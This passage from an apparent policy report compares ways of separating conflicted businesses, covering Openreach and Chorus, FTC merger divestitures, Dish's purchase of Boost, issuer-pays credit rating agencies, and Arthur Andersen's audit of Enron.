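Functional separation is cheaper at the start than full separation. BT did not have to divide its pension obligations, raise separate finance for Openreach or replace every shared system. Keeping both businesses in one group also makes some projects easier to coordinate. In the exchange closures, for example, BT holds the leases on the buildings, while Openreach has to move the regulated services out and consult the companies that use them.

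Common ownership can also make some investments worthwhile. Suppose an upgrade costs £100 million and brings Openreach £90 million in extra line charges, while BT's retail business earns another £30 million by selling faster broadband. BT as a whole gains £20 million. A separate network company would lose £10 million, and would refuse to build it unless the retailers contributed. The 2018 protocol lets Openreach ask BT for extra money for a project that would lose money but help Openreach's customers.

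However, the same reasoning can work against rivals. If rivals, rather than BT's retail business, would earn the £30 million, BT would lose £10 million on the upgrade and have no commercial reason to approve it, even though the benefit to the country might be the same.

Investment has risen sharply under the current arrangement. According to TelecomTV's *Ofcom finds even ground with FTTX update*, full-fibre networks reached 78% of UK homes by Ofcom's 2026 review, up from 6% in 2018. Openreach's share of this work is a programme of about £15 billion to reach 25 million homes and businesses, now due to finish in March 2027, three months late. These figures are strong evidence that a network company can invest heavily while a retailer owns it, but weaker evidence that common ownership caused the investment. Rivals were also building fibre, Ofcom overhauled its rules in 2021 to encourage everyone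 to build, and BT also owned Openreach in the earlier years when Ofcom thought Openreach was investing too little.

### Why Telecom gave up its network

New Zealand called its version of functional separation "operational separation". From 2008 an Independent Oversight Group monitored Telecom's compliance and reported to Telecom's board and the Commerce Commission, the country's competition regulator. According to TIM, an Italian telephone company, Telecom appointed two of the group's five members after consulting the commission, and the other three were independent.

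In September 2009 the New Zealand government announced its Ultra-Fast Broadband Initiative, a plan for a fibre network whose builders had to meet an independence requirement. Inland Revenue, the country's tax department, described the demerger of Chorus as a way to meet that requirement. If Telecom had kept its network and retail businesses together, it could have missed out on taking part, and new fibre lines could have replaced its copper ones.

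Telecom's retail business also stood to gain. According to Telecom New Zealand's *Form 6-K*, a filing with the US securities regulator, the business would face less Telecom-specific regulation, but only if the demerger went ahead. A supporter of the split quoted by IT Brief welcomed Telecom's change of mind after its "staunch opposition".

The demerger is poor evidence that operational separation had failed. The government offered Telecom a commercial opportunity and lighter regulation, and Telecom's shareholders voted for the split. BT had no comparable reason to give up Openreach.

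### Dividing the assets and sharing the computers

Chorus took the copper and fibre networks and most of Telecom's ducts, manholes and exchanges. Telecom kept its mobile network, its Australian business and its half share of the Southern Cross undersea cable. The two companies owned nothing jointly, but RNZ (2011) reported that both would use some assets, including computer systems, because duplicating them would cost more.

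A telephone company needs software to take orders, trace faults and send bills. According to Telecompaper's *NZ govt approves Telecom's asset allocation plan*, Chorus received the systems for managing wholesale customers, while Telecom kept those for managing services from end to end. This did not give each company a complete set, and Telecom argued that without sharing, the whole industry would have had to build new systems for old products. Telecom also wanted to make use of the money it had spent on separating systems since 2008, so in this respect operational separation had prepared it for the full split.

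The law required Telecom's plan for dividing its assets to include the main terms of any important sharing arrangements, according to the New Zealand Legislation's *Telecommunications (Structural Separation—Approval of Asset Allocation Plan) Order 2011* (2011). These arrangements had to maintain the earlier standard of service, could not advantage or disadvantage Telecom relative to other retailers, and had to keep Chorus from acquiring interests in the retail market. Scoop reported that either company would face significant penalties for breaching these principles.

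The change of ownership was quick. Telecom set up the Chorus companies on 1 July 2011 and distributed all its Chorus shares to its own shareholders on 30 November, according to the New Zealand Gazette (2011). But the sharing agreements allowed the companies to keep sharing computer systems after that date. It is hard to establish when they stopped using the last shared system, or what the replacements cost in total. Sharing reduced the immediate cost but postponed some of the work that a complete separation required.

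### What changed with the owners

| | Openreach | Chorus after the demerger |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | BT | Public shareholders, at first the same ones as Telecom's |
| Final approval of the budget | BT Group's board | Chorus's board |
| Retail business under the same parent | Yes | No |
| Expected to treat retailers equally | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator that monitors this | Ofcom | Commerce Commission |

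The demerger ended Telecom's control over Chorus's budget, a power that Ofcom criticised BT for keeping over Openreach. It also made Chorus's directors answerable to Chorus's own shareholders. Those who had sold their Telecom shares would gain nothing if Chorus helped Telecom take customers from another retailer. Openreach's directors, by contrast, have a legal duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and its shareholder is BT.

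Converge Digest reported that the government's terms prohibited Chorus from selling retail services, so Chorus could not recreate the old conflict of interest by opening its own retail business. By contrast, Openreach's network and BT's retail business still contribute to the same profits, whatever the internal rules.

Separation did not immediately end the ties between former colleagues in New Zealand either. Chorus's first chair, Sue Sheldon, came from Telecom's board. Telecom also still needed Chorus's lines to sell its services, as other retailers did. Chorus therefore had to promise equivalence of inputs, which meant the same terms, timescales and systems for every retailer. The Independent Oversight Group closed, and the Commerce Commission took over the monitoring.

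A network company also keeps its market power when its ownership changes. In September 2026 Ofcom blocked an Openreach discount of up to £9.50 a month for each new full-fibre customer, because rival networks could not match it and cover their costs, according to Ingham (2026), in *Ofcom orders Openreach to withdraw £9.50 full-fibre discount*. Openreach would have had a reason to offer the discount even if BT had sold it years earlier, because the discount threatened companies building rival networks. Ofcom (2026) has set rules for Openreach until March 2031 and will relax them gradually only "if competition takes root".

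## Dish and T-Mobile, and what the FTC found about divestitures

Antitrust agencies separate businesses much more often in merger reviews, where companies agree to sell assets to win approval, than in court cases like the one against AT&T. The buyer has to replace the competition lost in the merger, but it often still needs supplies, computer systems or staff from the merged company, which is now its rival.

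The FTC has studied dozens of these sales. In one of the best-known later cases, the Justice Department required T-Mobile to sell the mobile brand Boost as a condition of its merger with Sprint. Dish, a satellite television company, bought Boost in 2020. Six years later, Boost still leases network capacity from T-Mobile and AT&T.

### How the FTC graded its own orders

In early 2017 the FTC published a study of the 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012. According to the FTC's own summary, the orders affected 400 markets and included 79 divestitures to 121 buyers. The staff did not study them all in the same way. Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer, a law firm that advised clients on the results, described three methods:

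| Orders | Industries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A wide range | Interviews with the companies and others in the market, and seven years of data |
| 15 | Supermarkets, drug stores, funeral homes and health care facilities such as dialysis clinics | Questionnaires for the buyers |
| 24 | Pharmaceuticals | The FTC's own records and public data |

The best-known results come from the 50 case studies. The staff called an order a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years. An order was a qualified success if competition recovered more slowly, and a failure if it did not recover. Of the orders, 70% succeeded, 14% were qualified successes and 16% failed.

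The results were much worse when the companies had merged before the FTC acted. A quarter of those orders succeeded, half were qualified successes and a quarter failed. This was a small group, but the difference has a plausible explanation. By the time the FTC stepped in, the companies might have closed factories, dismissed employees, moved customers or shared confidential information, which an order cannot easily reverse.

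Most of the 50 cases were horizontal mergers, which are between competitors. A few were vertical mergers, which are between a company and its supplier or customer. For the vertical mergers, the FTC relied on conduct remedies, all of which it judged successful. For example, when PepsiCo bought its two largest bottlers in 2010, the FTC limited which PepsiCo employees could see the confidential plans of Dr Pepper Snapple, a competitor whose drinks the bottlers also handled. The result is encouraging for conduct remedies, but there are too few cases to support a general rule.

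### Ongoing businesses and selected assets

The study's clearest finding is that every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of the divestitures of selected assets. An ongoing business already operates on its own, with its own staff, customers and systems. Selected assets are a narrower package, such as a factory, a brand or a set of contracts, and the buyer has to supply whatever is missing.

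The FTC did not assign the packages at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the markets or the buyers. But what the buyers told the FTC suggests that the package itself was often a problem.

A factory or a chain of shops relies on back-office functions such as accounting, insurance, personnel and, above all, computing. The FTC admitted that these were more important and more complicated than its staff, the buyers or the sellers had expected. Some buyers had trouble even when the sale included these systems. Others relied on transition services from the seller and needed them for longer than planned.

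A buyer that has acquired a product but no factory may have to get the product from the seller until it can make its own. If the supply contract is too short, the buyer runs out of stock and loses customers, but a long one leaves it dependent on a competitor. Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer reported that the FTC responded by keeping these contracts short but allowing extensions.

Buyers also had trouble learning what they needed to know before they signed. Many had to inspect the business in a hurry because the merging companies wanted their own deal approved, and some had too little access to its buildings and employees. The seller knew the business best but had little reason to help a future competitor ask the right questions. The FTC now wants buyers to be able to speak directly to key employees, without going through the company making the acquisition.

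The success rate was 56% for orders where buyers had such concerns about the process, compared with 78% for the others. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a buyer whose business is struggling has more reason to complain about the process.

The FTC also found that many buyers were reluctant to raise problems with its staff, or with the monitor it often appoints to oversee the transition, while there was still time to fix them. It had found the same thing in 1999. A buyer that needs the seller's computers for another year may not want to start a dispute, though some buyers may have hoped to solve the problem themselves.

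That earlier study covered 35 orders from the first half of the 1990s and gives the most direct evidence on dependence. Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, summarises it in *Fixing the Fix* (Moss, 2024). Sellers regularly proposed weak buyers, and some acted to make the divested assets less competitive. In a third of the failed divestitures, the buyer could not compete effectively because of its continuing relationship with the seller.

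The FTC changed its practice after each study. After the 1999 study, it more often required an "upfront buyer", which the agency approves before the merger goes ahead. After the 2017 study, it looked harder at sales of only part of a business and at how the buyer was financing the purchase. A seller that provides critical back-office services may not charge the buyer more than the cost of providing them.

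*The uphill case for a post-Order divestiture* (Conner, 2019) describes how the FTC handles companies that want to merge first and find a buyer for the divested business later. FTC staff ask whether that business can survive without significant support from the merged company. The merging companies also pay for any monitor, as a standard term of the settlement.

### Two buyers that failed within a year

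A weak buyer can be hard to tell from a dependent one, as the sale of the car rental brand Advantage shows. When Hertz bought Dollar Thrifty, another car rental company, in 2012, the FTC made it sell Advantage, a smaller brand. The buyer did not run a conventional airport rental business and, according to Moss, remained heavily reliant on Hertz. Advantage filed for bankruptcy the following year, and the FTC then allowed Hertz to buy back some Advantage locations.

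In 2015 the supermarket companies Albertsons and Safeway merged, and Haggen, a regional grocer with fewer than 20 stores, bought 146 of theirs. Haggen later accused Albertsons of sabotaging the handover. Haggen was bankrupt within nine months, and Albertsons took back 33 of the stores. A company that small would have struggled to absorb so many stores even with an honest seller. A larger buyer might have recovered from a bad handover.

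### The dispute over the success rate

Moss argues that the FTC used a low standard for success. In the pharmaceutical cases, a divestiture could count as a success if the seller had merely transferred the assets. The FTC also did not consider what customers lost while competition was recovering. Both objections are sound, but the first does not apply to the 50 case studies, in which the FTC examined whether competition had returned. The second does apply to them, because a merger can raise prices for two years and still count as a success.

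The economist John Kwoka, the study's best-known critic, accepts in *Methodology Matters* (2024) that the study is the most comprehensive evaluation of merger remedies to date, but argues that substantial weaknesses in its methods undercut its conclusions. One reason for caution is that FTC staff were judging orders the FTC had written, and much of their evidence came from interviews with companies the agency regulates.

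Kwoka combined the results of many studies of past mergers in a 2015 book. Moss cites his finding that prices rose about as much after mergers with divestitures as after mergers approved without conditions. Simons (2020), in a speech as the FTC's chairman, called the work an important contribution and noted that Kwoka had been especially critical of conduct remedies. That criticism contrasts with the FTC's vertical cases, in which every remedy succeeded.

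FTC economists criticized the methods in Kwoka's book. Truth on the Market's *FTC Economists’ Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately “Weak” Merger Enforcement* (2017) quotes their main objections, which were that Kwoka relied on a small number of transactions in a few unrepresentative industries and departed from the standard statistical methods for combining studies. Kwoka replied that the economists had concentrated on one chapter and ignored relevant analysis elsewhere in the book, and one of them, Vita, published a rejoinder. The objections weaken Kwoka's claims about prices but do not address his later criticism of the FTC's own study.

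In an article on the website of the consultancy CRA, Steven Tenn calls the two approaches complementary, which seems right. Price data can show whether customers paid more after a divestiture, but only the people involved can explain that, for example, the new owner could not send out bills. The difference in success between divestitures of whole businesses and of partial packages is more convincing than the overall success rate, because lenient grading would probably have raised both groups' results.

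### What Dish bought, and what it had to rent

In 2018 T-Mobile and Sprint, the two smallest of the four national mobile networks in the United States, agreed to merge. The Justice Department accepted the merger in July 2019 on condition that Dish buy Sprint's prepaid business, most of it under the Boost brand, and build a new fourth network. Several states sued to stop the merger and lost. T-Mobile and Sprint merged in April 2020, and three months later Dish paid $1.4 billion for the prepaid business, which had about 9 million customers.

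Boost had a brand, customers and dealers, but its customers' phones had always used Sprint's network. In the FTC's terms, it looked more like a set of selected assets than an ongoing business. The settlement tried to fill the gaps:

- T-Mobile had to carry the calls and data of Dish's customers for seven years.
- It also had to provide transition services, including billing, customer care, SIM cards and the activation of phones, for up to two years, with a possible extension.
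- Dish could take over cell sites and shops that T-Mobile no longer needed.
- Dish could later buy Sprint's licences for radio frequencies around 800 megahertz (MHz), which carry well over long distances and into buildings. The price was about $3.6 billion.

AT&T had promised to keep buying from Lucent after the two separated. In Boost's case, the divested business's new owner, Dish, paid T-Mobile, which also owned a competing prepaid brand called Metro.

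That gave T-Mobile mixed incentives. Suppose it earned $10 a month from carrying each Boost customer and $20 from each Metro customer. If 100 people left Boost, T-Mobile would lose $1,000 a month in fees, but it would earn more overall if more than 50 of them joined Metro. The settlement prohibited unreasonable discrimination against Dish's customers, but T-Mobile could still hurt them through ordinary decisions about its own network.

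### The shutdown of Sprint's old network

Many Boost customers had phones that relied on CDMA, the older technology in Sprint's network. In October 2020 T-Mobile told Dish that it would switch CDMA off on 1 January 2022, but Dish had expected to have until July 2023. Dish told the FCC that a majority of Boost's customers still needed the old network, so it would have to replace millions of phones quickly or lose those customers.

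T-Mobile had a legitimate reason to hurry, because it could use the same frequencies for faster 5G service. It had also given Dish more than a year's notice and accused Dish of being slow to replace its customers' phones. But whatever its reasons, T-Mobile stood to gain customers, because people who need a new phone have a good opportunity to change companies, and its Metro shops were ready to serve them.

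In July 2021 the Justice Department wrote to both companies that it was gravely concerned about customers losing service, and urged them to prevent this. The next month, California's utilities regulator accused T-Mobile of misleading it about how long the old network would stay on. T-Mobile then postponed the shutdown by three months, to 31 March 2022, which was still more than a year earlier than Dish had planned.

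In July 2021 Dish also agreed to pay AT&T at least $5 billion over ten years to carry its customers. This improved Dish's bargaining position, because T-Mobile could now lose the access fees even if the customers stayed with Boost. Dish still depended on its competitors, however, since AT&T was one too.

Boost kept losing customers after the old network closed. Dish, which had bought several smaller mobile brands by the end of 2021, had about 8.5 million mobile customers at that point and about 7 million at the end of 2024.

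### The fourth network and its sale

Dish could end its dependence only by building its own network. It promised the FCC that its 5G service would cover 20% of the U.S. population by June 2022 and 70% by June 2023, and accepted penalties of up to $2.2 billion if it failed. It met both targets, but they measured how many people lived within reach of its signal, whether or not they were customers. Most of Boost's customers still used other companies' networks, partly because many older phones could not make full use of Dish's frequencies.

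The network was also expensive for a company that was losing television subscribers every year and owed more than $20 billion. Dish could not raise the money for Sprint's 800 MHz licences and let its option expire in 2024. Dish already owned licences near 600 MHz that could do much the same job, so Moss somewhat overstates the importance of the 800 MHz licences in calling them the centrepiece of the remedy. The failed purchase is better evidence that Dish was short of money. *SpaceX eyes US carrier acquisition for its growing cellular ambitions* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, agreed in October 2026 to pay $8 billion for spectrum in the same 800 MHz band.

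At the end of 2023, Dish merged with EchoStar, a satellite company that Dish's co-founder Charlie Ergen also controlled. In 2024 the FCC gave the combined company more time to meet its remaining deadlines, but in May 2025 a new FCC chairman opened a review of whether the company was using its frequencies properly. EchoStar risked losing licences worth more than the rest of its business. It withheld interest payments, citing the uncertainty, and then decided to sell licences.

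In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum licences to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion, half of it in SpaceX shares. EchoStar stopped trying to run a national radio network and began to shut down its cell sites, which ended the attempt to replace Sprint with a fourth national network. It planned to keep Boost's central computers, which manage customers' connections, and to use AT&T's antennas for most of the traffic.

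### Boost in 2026

Boost leases capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile, two of the three companies it was supposed to challenge. *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Boost lost 182,000 customers in the third quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected it to lose 74,000. That left it with nearly 7.2 million customers, about a fifth fewer than Dish bought.

EchoStar is also still dealing with the cost of the abandoned network. Its television businesses entered bankruptcy on 30 June 2026 with $14 billion of debt, after the AT&T sale was delayed (Law360, *DISH Hits Ch. 11 With $14B In Debt*). Most of their lenders had already agreed to a plan. Manfredi (2026), in *Dish Files for Court Approval of Prepackaged Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, explains that the plan would let Dish repay debt early without a penalty, so the filing was partly a way to use the expected sale proceeds.

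The network's suppliers are in a worse position. They had built or leased out equipment for a customer that no longer wanted it, and some sued. Dish asked the bankruptcy judge to freeze claims against its parent company, according to Law360's *Dish Sues To Block Suits By 5G Network Providers*. Dish Wireless, the subsidiary responsible for the network, has been negotiating with the towers' owners. On 4 November the judge extended their mediation by two weeks (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks*).

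Boost's dependence now also affects who might buy it. On 2 November the Washington Post reported that SpaceX had discussed buying Boost or working with it (Neenan, 2026, *SpaceX Reportedly in Talks to Buy or Partner with EchoStar’s Boost Mobile*). Neither company had confirmed the talks. SpaceX wants to compete with the national networks, and Boost's access to two of them would give it a quick start. But analysts doubt that SpaceX would inherit Boost's contracts with AT&T and T-Mobile (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*). Oberoi reports that T-Mobile's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, had already warned against letting SpaceX resell an existing carrier's service. If the analysts are right, AT&T and T-Mobile can make Boost much less valuable to any buyer they regard as a threat.

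### How much of the failure came from dependence

T-Mobile's decision to close Sprint's old network hurt Dish by forcing it to spend money and attention on replacing phones during the two years when it most needed to win customers and build its own network. A buyer that already had a network, or whose contract fixed the shutdown date, would have avoided this. Dish's lawyers could have anticipated the problem, because T-Mobile's plan to retire the network was well known.

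But a mobile provider that relies on a rival's network can still succeed. The cable companies Comcast and Charter sell mobile service over Verizon's network. Together they had about 4 million mobile lines in mid-2020 and about 20 million by late 2025. They had an advantage because they already sold home internet to tens of millions of households and could offer those customers a cheap bundle. Dish had a shrinking satellite television business and a prepaid brand whose customers could leave at any time.

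Dish's own decisions also made its position worse. It chose a new type of network that combined software and equipment from many suppliers, and its first commercial launch, in Las Vegas, came months late. It began building a national network while already heavily in debt, and rising interest rates then made borrowing more expensive. In its 2017 study, the FTC had warned about buyers with limited funds, and Dish had also never run a mobile network.

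On balance, Dish's finances and strategy explain more of the failure than T-Mobile's conduct does. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because the settlement created much of Dish's need for money. It gave Dish customers but no network, so Dish had to pay its competitors for access while spending billions trying to build its own. Selling Dish all of Sprint would have avoided that, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the merger, and Sprint was struggling.

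Dish, the Justice Department's chosen buyer for Boost, could also profit from its spectrum licences even if it failed as a competitor. It had been collecting them for years before the settlement, and their value depended on what other companies would pay for the frequencies. The two main spectrum sales of 2025 were worth about $40 billion, almost 30 times what Dish had paid for Boost.

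## Rating agencies, auditors and Meta's Oversight Board: who pays the judge

The separated companies in the antitrust cases mostly supplied things such as telephone lines or switches. Credit rating agencies and auditors instead judge the companies that hire them, and sometimes have to report what those companies would rather hide. They usually have their own owners, so they already have the independence that a spin-off would create. But most of them depend for their income on the companies they judge, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

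Although no antitrust court ordered the separations described here, they show how an evaluator behaves when either its owners or its source of income changes, but not both.

### How bond issuers came to pay for their ratings

A company can borrow by issuing bonds, which investors buy in return for interest. A credit rating estimates the risk that the company will fail to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only "investment grade" bonds, those in the upper part of the scale. A better rating therefore attracts more buyers and lowers the interest a company pays.

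Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), this model depended on stopping customers from sharing the ratings, and the agencies began charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Investors can now read most ratings for free. In 2008 S&P, one of the two largest agencies, charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. For a $500 million bond, that is up to $212,500. Senator Charles Schumer, quoted by the think tank Demos, compared the system to "allowing students to pay for their grades".

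S&P started charging issuers in July 1974, four years after its main rival, Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether who pays affects the rating. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. If bonds had simply become safer in those years, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

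While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

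This is good evidence that who pays a rating agency matters separately from who owns it, because the publisher McGraw-Hill owned S&P both before and after the change. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, so its earlier ratings were not necessarily more accurate. But it raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. An agency merely correcting its own strictness would have had no reason to single out those bonds.

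Charging investors creates a conflict too. An insurer that may hold only investment-grade bonds can earn more if an agency gives that grade to a riskier bond with a higher interest rate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

### Moody's after its separation from Dun & Bradstreet

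Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells business information, owned Moody's for almost four decades, until the two separated in October 2000. The rating business had earned about 51% of the group's operating profit, according to Zwanger in *Dun & Bradstreet No Longer Moody*.

The split gave Moody's its own shareholders, but bond issuers continued to provide most of its income. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's analyst, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, that the split also allowed senior managers to receive shares and options in Moody's itself. Before the split, he said, Moody's had been a profitable but "somewhat neglected" subsidiary with an extremely conservative culture. *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P* (Barr, 2010) reported that another former employee, Gary Witt, described managers who were preoccupied with taking market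 share from S&P.

The ratings support the former employees' account, which might otherwise be put down to nostalgia. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) compared Moody's with S&P before and after the separation. Issuers paid both agencies, but S&P remained a division of McGraw-Hill, which makes it a useful comparison. Moody's ratings became significantly more favourable to issuers relative to S&P's, especially for clients with whom Moody's had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings predicted defaults any better.

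The new shareholders created another conflict of interest. From 2001 to 2010, two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's, and both also had large stakes in companies that issued bonds. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of the most important of those companies more favourably than S&P or Fitch, the third large agency, did. This does not mean that either shareholder asked for favours, since Moody's managers knew who their largest owners were and could have favoured those companies without being asked.

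S&P remained inside a larger group, and its ratings of mortgage securities also failed badly in the financial crisis, so it doesn't follow that Moody's should have stayed with Dun & Bradstreet. Moody's separation seems to have made an existing problem worse by giving managers a more direct share in the profits from pleasing issuers.

### Ratings shopping before 2008

In the years before the crisis, much of the agencies' growth came from rating securities that banks built out of home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the borrowers' payments in slices. The slices that were paid first were the safest and received AAA ratings. The more of the pool a bank could sell as AAA, the more money it made.

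The bank could show its plans to several agencies and ask each for a preliminary view. It then hired the one or two whose answers it liked best. Under this practice, known as ratings shopping, the other agencies usually earned little or nothing, and investors did not see their opinions.

Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies examine a $1 billion pool and estimate that $740 million, $780 million and $820 million of it deserve an AAA rating. The correct figure is $780 million, and the other two are honest mistakes. If the bank hires only the most generous agency, investors will buy $40 million of bonds with a rating that is too high. The two agencies that lost the work also have a reason to be more generous next time.

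The bank's control of information made this easier. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, because they could work from its published accounts. Becker and Milbourn point out that the agencies could not rate mortgage securities this way. A bank could keep the details of the loan pool from any agency it had not hired.

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. It also rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, which repackaged such securities and other debts. The commission's final report found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee that investigated Moody's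 and S&P found that both agencies were vulnerable to banks' threats to take their business elsewhere, and described the result as "a race to the bottom". The ratings also failed for other reasons, including models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Some evidence supports issuer-pays. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that even among mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. It concluded that issuer-pays produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. But agencies can rank bonds in the right order and still rate all of them too highly, and an insurer allowed to buy anything above a certain grade needs the grade itself to be right.

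In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three large agencies under which banks would pay for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities as well as final ratings. An agency could then earn a fee even if the bank disliked its opinion. But the bank could still choose which agency to hire for the rating that investors would see.

### Whether more competition improved ratings

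If issuers have too much influence over two large agencies, a third might help by giving investors another opinion, but it might also give issuers another agency to turn to for a rating. Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's growth to see which effect was stronger. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare changes in Moody's and S&P ratings across industries between 1995 and 2006.

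The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained more of the market. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share went with an average rise of 0.19 steps in companies' ratings, equivalent to roughly one company in five moving up one step. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for lasting differences between companies and for changes in their accounts, the effect shrank to about one company in nine.

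The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Shopping does not explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn prefer an explanation based on reputation. An agency that refuses to flatter a client loses some income now, but recovers it later if its reputation brings in profitable work. Once a third agency takes some of that future work, a good reputation is worth less.

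Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they allowed for unobserved differences between industries that might have influenced both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relation between the two. Becker and Milbourn also cite research on insurance company ratings, in which the arrival of a second agency improved the information. The effect of competition under issuer-pays is therefore less certain than the effect of who pays, which S&P's change in 1974 tests more cleanly.

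### The Dodd-Frank proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to stop banks from choosing which agency gave mortgage securities and similar products their first rating. Under an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, a new board would have assigned an agency to each product. The bank would still have paid the agency, but it could not have rewarded generous ratings with more work.

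The final Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required a study of this proposal instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had two years to complete it, and then had to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never adopted an assignment system.

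There were reasonable objections. An agency that receives work automatically may see little point in improving its methods, and investors might treat an assigned rating as a government guarantee. Someone would also have to measure the agencies' accuracy, which is difficult when a bond can take ten years to default. A board could have given agencies a reason to improve by assigning more work to those with better records, but that would have made measuring accuracy more important.

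The SEC chose milder measures. One rule required banks to make the information they gave to a hired agency available to other agencies, which could then publish unsolicited ratings. In 2014 the SEC also barred employees who sold an agency's services from taking part in its ratings. This is functional separation inside the agency, but the sales staff and analysts still work for a company that needs issuers' business.

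### Arthur Andersen and its two consulting businesses

Auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. Although their opinion is for investors, the company pays for it. By the 1990s the large accounting firms also earned a great deal from consulting, often for the companies they audited. An auditor who objected to a client's accounts could put both the audit and consulting fees at risk.

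Arthur Andersen appeared to have shed its conflict of interest when its consulting arm left. In 1989 its partners had divided the business into Arthur Andersen, for auditing and tax, and Andersen Consulting, for technology and management advice. The more profitable unit had to share some of its profits with the other, so the consultants ended up paying the auditors large sums. Meanwhile, the auditors built a second consulting business that competed with the first. Andersen Consulting took the dispute to arbitration in 1997, won its independence in August 2000 and renamed itself Accenture on 1 January 2001. Accenture has since moved into evaluation itself, in a partnership with Anthropic that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

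The partners separated over money, and nobody required the auditors to give up consulting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, including tax services and consulting. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, which checks a company's own controls. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits.

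The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered far more to the partners in Houston who ran it. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Around the same time, Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, was objecting to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from the account.

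A ban on consulting would have removed up to $27 million of Enron's payments to Andersen but left the $25 million audit fee. Enron would still have been one of the firm's most valuable clients and could still have hired another auditor. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its employees.

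### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set new rules for the auditors of public companies:

- An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. The law bans several other services as well.
- Independent directors on the client's audit committee, rather than its executives, hire the auditor and set its pay. They must also approve any other work the auditor does for the company.
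- The partner in charge of an audit must leave the account after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can punish them. A compulsory levy pays for it, so no company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection.

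These rules would have prohibited some of the work that Andersen did for Enron. They also gave executives less say in hiring the auditor who checks their figures. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit committee represents shareholders, who may not welcome news that lowers the value of their shares.

The ban applies only to an auditor's own clients, so accounting firms can sell the same consulting services to everyone else. PwC, one of the largest, sold its consulting arm to IBM in 2002 but, like Andersen, later built a new one once the work looked profitable.

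### The auditor trial in Gujarat

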